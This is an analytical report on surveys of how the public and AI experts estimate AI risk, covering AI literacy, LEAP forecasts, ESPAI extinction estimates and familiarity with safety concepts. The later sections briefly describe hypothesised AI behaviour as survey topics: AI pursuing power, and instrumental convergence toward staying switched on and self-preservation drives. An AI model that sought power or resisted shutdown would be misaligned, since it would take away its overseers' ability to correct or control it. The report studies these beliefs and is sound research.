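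| Study | Sample | Measure of receptivity to AI | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with statements such as "AI makes my life easier" | −0.60 |
| 2 | 234 US undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool in six months | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks | −0.32 |
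| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with statements like those in study 1 | −0.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person on 26 tasks | −0.19 |
| 7 | 1,006 online participants | Preference for AI over a person on ten tasks | Negative or positive, depending on the task |

The correlations were calculated from the test statistics in the paper. The largest one deserves the least weight because it compares countries instead of people. It measured literacy with an index of national AI talent, based on job titles, programming activity and online courses, which is a poor measure of what an average citizen knows. The correlation also shrank by about a third after the researchers adjusted for national development.

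Tully and colleagues' explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't understand it. To them, a program that tells a funny story appears to have a sense of humor, and the awe this inspires makes them want to use it. Someone who knows that the program works by matching patterns is less impressed. In study 4, people with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this agreement statistically accounted for part of their greater receptivity.

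Study 7 is a better test because the researchers controlled which tasks people considered. People with lower literacy were keener on AI for tasks that seemed to need distinctly human qualities, while people with higher literacy were keener on it for tasks that seemed to need qualities people and machines share, such as logic. The magic explanation predicts this reversal, which would be hard to explain if people with low scores just liked technology. The researchers couldn't randomly assign literacy, though, so something else about people with low scores could still produce the pattern.

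The finding on actual use is also less general than it first appeared. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalyzed study 3 and separated the writing assistant from the four tools for images, scheduling, web design and health. Literacy did not significantly predict use of the writing assistant. People with lower literacy scores were more likely to have tried the other tools, but there was little sign that they used them intensively. The title of the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) is too broad for this result, because most people now think of AI as chatbots.

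Wanting to use AI is very different from thinking it is safe for humanity. A person can use a chatbot every day because it saves time and still believe that AI might kill everyone. Giving it up would mean losing that time and would do almost nothing to lower the risk.

Study 5 offers direct evidence of this. The researchers asked participants how much they feared that AI would turn against humans, make humans obsolete, make people lose their humanity, or make them lose the ability to connect with each other. People with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI, but they also feared it more and thought it less capable. Treating receptivity as a measure of low fear would therefore have reversed the relationship between literacy and fear.

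The correlation with fear is small, at about −0.11. A participant one standard deviation below average in literacy scored about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point fear scale. Two of the four fears, losing our humanity and losing the ability to connect, aren't about catastrophe. The test had only 17 questions, which the researchers selected from ones written by two chatbots. They recorded gender, age and income but not education. Graduates score higher on AI tests and are more willing to dismiss the risk of extinction, so the result might reflect schooling rather than knowledge of AI.

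Even so, this result is one of the few that relate tested knowledge to views on something close to catastrophic risk, and it is in the opposite direction from the self-rated results on strong concern. It is weak evidence that knowing how today's AI works makes people a little less afraid. A correlation of 0.11 explains only about 1% of the differences in fear between people, so the result doesn't support the idea that fear of AI comes mostly from ignorance.

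What people know about AI may matter more than how much they know. Verí describes a study of 800 Israeli internet users in which those who knew more about AI's role in society, and about how to judge claims made by AI, trusted generative AI less. Low trust isn't the same as fear, but scores on a test about neural networks would probably relate to worry differently than scores on a test about AI's social effects.

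Whether computer science students are more concerned about AI than other students can depend on how the question is worded. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) surveyed 139 students, nearly all currently enrolled and mostly from computing programs at one US university. When the questionnaire named a risk outright, computer science students were more concerned than students from other fields. On autonomous weapons, they averaged 4.08 out of 5, compared with 2.74 for the others. When the questionnaire described drones that respond to threats by themselves, without naming any risk, the two groups rated the danger almost equally (3.54 and 3.61). Across all ten scenarios of this kind, danger ratings did not differ significantly between fields, but computer science students were more willing to adopt the systems.

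Yu and colleagues suggest that familiarity gives people a sense of control and makes them less sensitive to harm. They cite *An artificial intelligence perspective* (Said, Potinteu and colleagues, 2023), which covers how knowledge and confidence shape the perceived risks and benefits of AI. A simpler explanation is that computing students have learned which words count as AI risks and react to them. Little data supports either explanation, because the comparison group had only 23 students, many of whom were recruited by other participants.

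### Use of AI and work in technology

Use of AI is easier to measure than knowledge of it, but the two are not the same. In the Rutgers survey, daily users scored no better than anyone else. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what effect AI would have over the next ten years. In this table, heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and non-users had not used it at all.

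| Share expecting a negative effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

The 25-point gap between heavy users and non-users in the top row is far outside sampling error, and larger than any gap in concern between education or income groups in the 2026 polls. But heavy users are as likely as non-users to be pessimistic about jobs and privacy, although non-users are more likely to choose "very negative" on both. Heavy users seem to expect many of the same harms and to think that the benefits make up for them.

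The gap also doesn't show that using AI makes people more optimistic, because people who already dislike AI may avoid it. Annenberg didn't ask about catastrophe. Users and non-users agree on some harms and differ on others, so the overall gap is a poor basis for guessing what they think about extinction.

Work in technology, another possible sign of knowledge, had little relation to concern in YouGov's February and March 2026 poll. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned that a technology would end the human race and 51% were unconcerned, compared with 41% and 45% of all adults. When unsure respondents are left out, the small difference in concern reverses, to about 46% of tech workers and 48% of all adults.

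If a tenth of YouGov's 2,177 respondents had worked in technology, the margin of error on their figure would be about seven points even before weighting. YouGov's result is best read as showing no detectable difference. These respondents also can't be treated as AI experts, because the technology industry employs salespeople, recruiters and accountants, and YouGov didn't mention AI in the question.

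Among respondents who had worked in technology, 74% thought that a technology was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so, compared with 65% of all adults. They were not noticeably more worried about extinction, which suggests that believing in very capable machines is not enough to make people fear it.

### Trends over time

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac they had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. These trends do not establish that people tried AI and disliked it.

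The figures don't show that. Suppose that in the first year 50 out of 100 people use AI, and 15 users and 25 non-users are negative about it. In the second year 60 people use AI, and 18 users and 32 non-users are negative. Use has risen by ten points and negative views have risen from 40% to 50%, yet 30% of users are negative in both years. The negative share rose only among non-users, from 50% to 80%.

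Part of Quinnipiac's increase also comes from a fall in the share of people with no opinion, from 18% to 11%. Among people who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm than good rose from 54% to 62%.

Comparisons between age groups can mislead in the same way. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, noted that younger Americans are the most familiar with AI tools and the least optimistic about jobs, and said that "AI fluency and optimism here are moving in opposite directions." That is true across generations, but Annenberg's summer survey suggests the reverse for individuals. Adults under 30 were less likely than those aged 65 and over to be non-users (15% against 34%) and much more likely to expect AI to harm the country (47% against 30%). Yet heavy users in the same survey were far less pessimistic than non-users.

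The choice of dates also matters. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Concern on this measure therefore barely changed in the year when Quinnipiac recorded a large rise in AI use. The exception is adults under 30, whose share rose from 47% to 55% between 2025 and 2026.

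Following the same people over time is a better approach. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of its respondents in both February–March and June–July 2026. The share of them expecting AI to harm the country fell by 1.4 points, which is within the 3.7-point margin of error. In Annenberg's separate figures for users and non-users, pessimism rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users. But Annenberg sorted people by their use in each wave, and the share of non-users grew from 16% to 21%. If some users who were already pessimistic gave up AI between the waves, that would have raised pessimism among non-users and lowered it among the remaining users without anyone changing their mind. To find out whether using AI changes people's views, researchers would need to compare panelists who started using it with similar panelists who did not.

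## How AI experts and the public answer the same questions

AI experts are far more hopeful about AI than the public is, but they consider some kinds of harm more likely. In a 2026 forecasting panel, experts gave AI a much higher chance than the public did of causing a deadly or extremely costly event by 2050. But in two 2023 surveys, the public rated existential risks as more likely than experts did. Experts expect AI to become more capable, which explains some of this pattern but probably not all of it.

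A fair comparison of AI experts and the public requires asking both the same question, which rules out surveys of experts alone, such as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI.

### Hopes and everyday harms

The largest such comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. In the summer and fall of 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found among US-based authors and presenters at AI conferences. There is no list of all AI experts to check such a sample against, so the results describe only the experts who replied.

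Among experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The gap between the two groups varied widely across questions.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
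| AI is more likely to harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| Highly worried about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly worried about loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Highly worried about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Highly worried about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

The experts were hardly carefree. They worried about bias and inaccurate information as much as everyone else did, and 55% of them had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public. The gap in worry is mainly about jobs and human connection. (It also depends a little on who the experts are, since 53% of the men among them were more excited than concerned but only 30% of the women.)

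None of the specific harms Pew Research Center asked about was a catastrophe. Besides the worries in the table, they included impersonation, misuse of personal data and people not understanding what AI can do. The results are good evidence that experts are generally more hopeful than the public, but they don't show whether experts think a disaster is more or less likely.

Experts aren't always less worried than the public about harms well short of catastrophe. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Comparing General Public Views with Expert Opinions* covers the effects people expected AI to have by 2040. Technology experts were more likely than the public to expect mostly negative effects on wealth inequality (70% against 37%), politics and elections (67% against 51%), privacy (79% against 66%) and basic human rights (54% against 41%). The public was more pessimistic about employment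 (55% against 43%), and the two groups were level on personal relationships. Which group looks more worried therefore depends on which effects a survey asks about.

### LEAP's panel and its forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a better source on large-scale harm because its researchers ask for probabilities of defined events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, launched the panel in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. At launch the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

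The label "expert" is broader in LEAP than in Pew's survey, since many of LEAP's experts have never built an AI system. Their forecasts aren't unusually bold either. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting.

The public group's results need more caution because the group consists largely of people who had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but weighting can't make them resemble people who would never join a forecasting study.

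LEAP's public group is probably more favorable to AI than the actual public. In the April and May 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists judged AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Of LEAP's experts, 57.5% expected a positive effect, almost the same as the 56% in Pew's expert sample. But 42% of LEAP's public group expected one, compared with 17% of Pew's. Other polls from the 18 months or so between the surveys don't show Americans warming to AI, so a change in opinion probably doesn't explain the gap.

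Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, LEAP's researchers asked experts, superforecasters and the public how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

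Experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Both groups gave even odds that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2035.

Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a question about severe harm. A single airliner crash can kill far more people than that, and most people still think air travel is worth having. A forecaster could be nearly certain that an event will meet this threshold and not fear at all for humanity's survival.

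LEAP's researchers also asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which would be over 800 million people at today's population. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives experts' estimates for an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Experts' median for the smaller event by 2050 was about 30 times that 2%. These figures cover only experts, so the public's estimate for a disaster on this scale could be higher or lower. The public's 35% for the smaller event doesn't settle the question, because people who think a deadly accident less likely than experts do may still think extinction more likely.

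### Experts' professional backgrounds

An expert's profession made little difference to LEAP's early forecasts. The researchers compared four groups in pairs (computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists) on questions about how fast AI would progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20, so a few differences may be real, but the comparisons overlap (the same economists appear in three of the six pairs), so the count can't establish that. There was no sign of the commonly assumed split between skeptical economists and AI company employees who expect rapid progress.

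Experts' trust in companies did vary by employer. In Pew's survey, 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. LEAP's comparison covers only how quickly AI will improve, which people can agree on even if they disagree about whether companies are trustworthy. It therefore doesn't rule out large differences between professions in estimates of the risk of catastrophe. It also groups people by profession, so safety specialists could be in any of the four groups.

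### Surveys in which the public expected worse

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, found that the public was more pessimistic than AI experts. In October 2023, they surveyed 118 authors from three leading machine learning conferences and 396 registered US voters. Respondents used sliders to rate how likely each of 18 risks was within "the next decade or two" and how much impact it would have. The risks ranged from loss of privacy and job disruption to terrorist attacks, the collapse of civilization and human extinction.

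Voters rated the risks as both likelier and more harmful than experts did. They also rated the existential risks as more likely, with a regression coefficient of 0.656. The model was a beta regression, which researchers use for answers between 0% and 100% and which normally works in log-odds. On that reading, if experts' average for an existential risk were 10%, voters' average would be about 18%:

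odds = (0.10 / 0.90) × e^0.656 ≈ 0.21, and 0.21 / 1.21 ≈ 0.18

AI experts and the public ranked the risks in broadly the same way. Both judged existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much worse if they happened.

The samples were modest. The researchers emailed 8,000 authors, and about 1.5% finished the survey. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that the experts who responded may have been unusually worried or unworried. The weights on the voter sample had a design effect of 2.8, making it about as precise as a simple random sample of 141 people.

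A German study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), found a bigger gap on extinction. It surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands. The study later appeared in the journal *AI & Society* as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), but the researchers collected the data in early 2023 (Petrova, 2026, *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*), only months after ChatGPT came out.

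Participants used six-point scales to rate short statements about AI ten years from now. The researchers converted the likelihood ratings to a scale from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen).

| Statement about AI in ten years | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| It destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 |
| It considers humans a threat | −46.7 | −11.6 |
| Humans can no longer control it | −24.2 | +18.1 |
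| It is more intelligent than humans | −5.9 | +17.6 |
| It determines warfare | +39.8 | +23.8 |
| It improves our health | +69.3 | +19.7 |
| Criminals misuse it | +90.5 | +67.7 |

On the original scale, the public's average answer on the destruction of humanity was the third of six options, while the experts' was between the first and second. These scores are not probabilities, so −19.8 does not translate into a chance of extinction. An average on the "will happen" side for losing control of AI by about 2033 is still striking.

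Each person saw only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 experts rated each one. If the individual ratings had a standard deviation of 60, the margin of error on a gap would be about 25 points. The gaps on destroying humanity (56 points) and losing control (42 points) are well above that margin. The gap on AI becoming more intelligent than humans (about 24 points) is borderline.

Part of the extinction gap may come from how people used the scale. The public's average ratings stayed closer to the middle than the experts' did. This alone would make the public rate far-fetched disasters as more likely than experts do, and near-certainties, such as criminal misuse, as less likely. It can't explain the whole gap, because the public gave low ratings to other outcomes. It rated AI as less likely to help people have better relationships (−46.3) or to increase social justice (−38.8) than to destroy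 humanity.

### Why expected benefit and expected harm can rise together

LEAP's experts were more hopeful than the public, but also more likely to expect a harmful event. A person can hold both views without contradiction. At least half of LEAP's superforecasters put the chance of the harmful event at 70% or more, and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive. If the same people answered both surveys, at least about a fifth of them held both views (50 + 69.8 − 100 = 19.8%).

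One explanation is that experts expect AI to become more capable. A system that can discover drugs can do more good than one that drafts emails, but also more damage if it fails or somebody misuses it. LEAP's spring 2026 surveys fit this explanation well.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year when AI completes 8-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
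| Expect a positive overall effect on the US | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median chance of the harmful event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

(The eight hours are how long a human expert would need.) Superforecasters expected the fastest progress, the most benefit and the most harm, while the public expected the slowest progress, the least benefit and the least harm. Superforecasters weren't chosen for technical work on AI, so technical knowledge can't fully explain the views they share with experts. But when panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040, experts' average was slightly higher than superforecasters', and the public's was again the lowest.

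Three groups are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many ways besides what they expect of AI. LEAP's conditional forecasts are a stronger test because the same people answer for two different futures. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Researchers asked about catastrophe in one survey and benefits in the next. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the second survey.

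| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Experts associate more capable AI with both a fivefold increase in the chance of catastrophe this century and ten more years of life. This shows that the capability explanation describes how experts think. Differences in temperament between experts and the public can't produce this result, because the comparison doesn't include the public.

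In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether harm would ever reach 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt protective rules. On that view, a high chance of an event that kills 50 people is almost reassuring, because the event might prevent something worse.

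### How much capability can explain

Whether the explanation also accounts for the gap between experts and the public is harder to establish. Suppose a person gives rapid progress a probability *p*, and thinks the harmful event has a chance *a* if progress is rapid and *b* if it isn't. Their overall estimate is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

If experts and the public agreed on *a* and *b* and differed only in *p*, the gap between their estimates would be

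(*p*<sub>experts</sub> − *p*<sub>public</sub>) × (*a* − *b*)

LEAP's gap is 27 points (62 − 35). Since *a* − *b* can't be more than 100 points, experts would have to give rapid progress a probability at least 27 points higher than the public does to account for the gap. A 27-point difference would be enough only if the event were certain with rapid progress and impossible without it. If rapid progress raised the event's probability from 40% to 80%, which seems more realistic, the two groups would have to differ by about 68 points.

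The measured differences in expectations are smaller. In LEAP's first survey, experts on average gave a 63% chance that AI would be at least as important by 2040 as a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and the public gave 43%. This 20-point difference has probably grown, because experts raised their ratings of AI's importance more than the public did between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. However, the question was about AI's importance, not rapid progress. LEAP's researchers also asked about the rapid scenario, but the answers weren't plain probabilities, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now has corrected wording. The formula also applies to averages, while LEAP's figures for the harmful event are medians.

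With those reservations, the two groups' expectations about progress seem too similar to explain the whole gap. Compared with experts, LEAP's public probably also thinks that AI of any given ability is less likely to cause serious harm. Similarly, for benefits, both groups expected fewer deaths from disease in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, but the difference was smaller among the public. So the public may expect both slower progress and smaller consequences from whatever progress there is.

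The 2023 surveys are hard to reconcile with this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues told every respondent that advanced AI was "expected to transform society as it outperforms humans" at more and more tasks, which should have brought experts' and voters' expectations of AI's abilities closer together. Voters still gave higher estimates of harm, which suggests that they thought AI of a given ability was more dangerous than experts did, the opposite of what LEAP's figures imply.

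Differences between the studies may explain this. LEAP's event has a fixed threshold, but one of the 18 risks in the 2023 survey was a malfunction causing "a significant loss of life", and a voter might count fewer deaths as significant than an expert would. LEAP's public participants are also unusually favorable to AI. The two surveys were nearly three years apart, and AI improved greatly in that time.

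The German results fit the capability explanation more easily. The public was more inclined than experts to think that AI would surpass human intelligence within ten years, and that it would escape control or destroy humanity. Experts gave higher ratings to criminal misuse and to AI's role in war, which do not require superhuman AI. Each group may have expected the harms it thought AI would be capable of causing. But the gap between the public and experts was more than twice as large on extinction as on intelligence, so different views of AI's abilities are unlikely to be the only reason.

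Brauner and colleagues offer another explanation of experts' optimism, that experts give risk less weight when they judge whether a development is good or bad. They fitted an equation for each group, with every rating on the scale from −100 to +100:

Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Experts gave risk less weight than the public did, but they were more positive overall because they expected more benefit and less risk to themselves. In the public's equation, the difference in benefit accounts for over 70% of the change. The public's average ratings were 34.7 for risk and −5.2 for benefit. Putting those into the experts' equation gives a value of −20.1, which is close to the public's actual average of −19.7 and far below the experts' −4.0. Experts who saw the same risks and benefits as the public would therefore have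 been about as negative, despite giving risk less weight.

Experts' higher expectations of AI have held up better than the public's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better, but were still too slow. In LEAP's first surveys, for example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*

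This record makes experts' views of AI's abilities more credible than the public's. It gives much less reason to trust experts' estimates of harm, which also depend on how companies, governments and criminals behave.

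## Why experts disagree with one another

AI experts disagree so widely about catastrophe that no single number can represent their views. In surveys between 2022 and 2026, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster was 0.38% among superforecasters, 5% among AI researchers and 25% among leaders in AI safety. Members of the same group can differ even more. Seniority and employer explain very little of the disagreement among researchers. Those who have thought more about the risk, or know the safety literature better, tend to be more worried, but it is hard to tell whether this engagement causes the worry or results from it.

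### The range of opinion among AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 survey and was published in a journal in October 2025. The researchers invited every author they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 took part.

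These figures are three years old but appear to be the latest available. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, and in October 2025 it promised the results "soon" in its *FAQ*. By May 2026, it had not posted them on its blog.

Participants had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%. Each participant also answered one of three questions more directly about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

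The experts' answers were spread out on both sides of the 5% median, so the median does not represent a consensus.

| Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 42% |
| 5% to under 10% | 20% |
| 10% or more | 38% |

If two of these researchers are picked at random, there is a 32% chance (2 × 0.42 × 0.38) that one answered under 5% and the other 10% or more. The odds implied by those answers differ by a factor of more than 2.1. In the 2023 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, voters' odds for existential risks were about 1.9 times those of AI experts. So nearly a third of pairs of researchers disagree by more than voters and AI experts did on average.

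That comparison is a little unfair, because individuals always vary more than averages do, and voters disagree among themselves too. But it does mean you can't infer much about someone's view of the risk from knowing they are an AI researcher.

Some of the other published figures are higher because a few very high answers raise the mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2% on the first of the three direct questions. A journalist could report either number as "what AI researchers think".

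The median for the "extremely bad" outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. But between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave this outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The 2022 sample was much smaller and came from only two conferences, though Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, authors from those two conferences answered much like the rest.

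Other surveys of technical researchers have produced lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of machine learning authors in which the median for the same outcome was 2%. They also cite a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, in which 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

### Optimists who expect a risk of disaster

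Many of the researchers surveyed in ESPAI saw a real chance of both good and bad outcomes. Overall, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

When Grace and colleagues asked how far concerns about future AI risk come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of participants answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Since 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, at least one researcher in eight must hold both views. The two can be consistent, because a researcher can think that most worried people have the wrong scenario in mind and still believe that another one poses a serious risk.

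The spread in estimates could come from disagreement about when high-level machine intelligence will be built, since individual forecasts ranged over many decades. It can't come from disagreement about whether it will be built, because every participant had to assume that it will exist. The spread could also come from different ideas of how such machines will behave. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The only trait with a median below even odds was taking actions to attain power, and participants didn't agree on that one either. Many arguments that AI will cause extinction depend on this trait, so someone who thinks it unlikely has a good reason to give a low estimate of the risk.

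The same researchers were split on how fast AI should advance. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may well have shifted in three years of rapid progress, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because the newer survey asked about stopping and the earlier one asked which speed would make researchers most optimistic.

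### Seniority, employer, region and prior thought

Worry about an extremely bad outcome is nearly as common among the most cited researchers as among all participants, which suggests that it doesn't come mainly from inexperienced researchers. Among those with 1,000 or more citations, 59% gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with 10,000 or more and 58% of all participants. The share falls slightly with time in the field, from 54% among people with at least five years' experience to 48% among those with at least 20. Grace and colleagues don't give the sizes of these groups, so the decline could be due to chance.

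Researchers in industry and in universities had the same median on the extinction questions, 5%. Answers differed more by region, with a median of 10% among researchers who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. The researchers from Asia also expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than the others, which might explain their higher risk estimates, though other regional differences could too.

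Grace and colleagues also asked how much participants had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median answer to the extinction questions was 9% among those who had thought about them "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5% among those who had thought about them little or very little.

One table in the paper makes this difference look far bigger, but it is probably wrong. It reports that 71% of the researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. If that were right, the first group's median would be above 10%, but another table in the same paper puts it at 5%. The 71% doesn't fit the overall result either. The two groups contain about 1,700 people, and the percentages imply that about 1,000 of them gave more than 10%. Only 38% of all 2,704 participants, or about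 1,030 people, gave 10% or more, so almost none of the remaining 1,000 could have done so. The medians of 9% and 5% are safer to use.

Even those medians differ only modestly compared with the range of opinion in the whole sample. AI Impacts found that the median was also 5% among people who had hardly considered the subject. This is evidence against the idea that researchers with a special interest in the danger pushed up the headline figure, because the median should then have been lower in this group.

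Grace and colleagues leave open why experts who have thought more about the risk give higher estimates. Thinking about a subject should usually improve someone's judgment of it, but people who are already worried have more reason to think about it.

### Knowing the language of AI safety

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked more closely at what AI experts have read. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The 111 participants were mostly academics who had published at a leading machine learning conference, along with some engineers, doctoral students and ten safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from the safety literature:

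- the AI alignment problem, which is the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values reliably
- scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves
- instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goal is
- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should aim for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed

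| Concept | Know it well or a fair amount | Never heard of it or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. The paper's abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it, but others had also heard of it or knew a little about it. These are self-ratings, which were a very poor guide to tested knowledge of AI in other samples. They may be more accurate here, since it is easier to remember whether you have met a technical term than to judge how well you understand a whole subject.

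Field then asked participants how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. The answers form what he calls two worldviews. In one, AI is a controllable tool: future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop its own drives, including self-preservation.

Field found these worldviews by looking at which beliefs tend to go together, but the beliefs are only loosely correlated. For example, the correlation between thinking that AI that outperforms humans is too far off to worry about and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.33. One belief accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other, so many people could hold a mixture of views. 77% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43%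 agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

The differences between professions were larger. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers also agreed much more strongly that existing machine learning methods can produce AI that outperforms the best human scientists (3.57, compared with 2.40 and 2.29). They therefore differed from the other groups about what AI can become as well as how dangerous it would be. However, most of the safety researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship program that supported the survey, and ten people are too few to represent a field.

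### Does learning the concepts raise concern?

Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it, but the correlations between familiarity and belief give this only limited support.

| Familiarity with | AI will be a tool without goals | Risks are overstated | We can always turn AI off | Self-preservation drives will emerge | Researchers should be concerned |
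|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Scalable oversight | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
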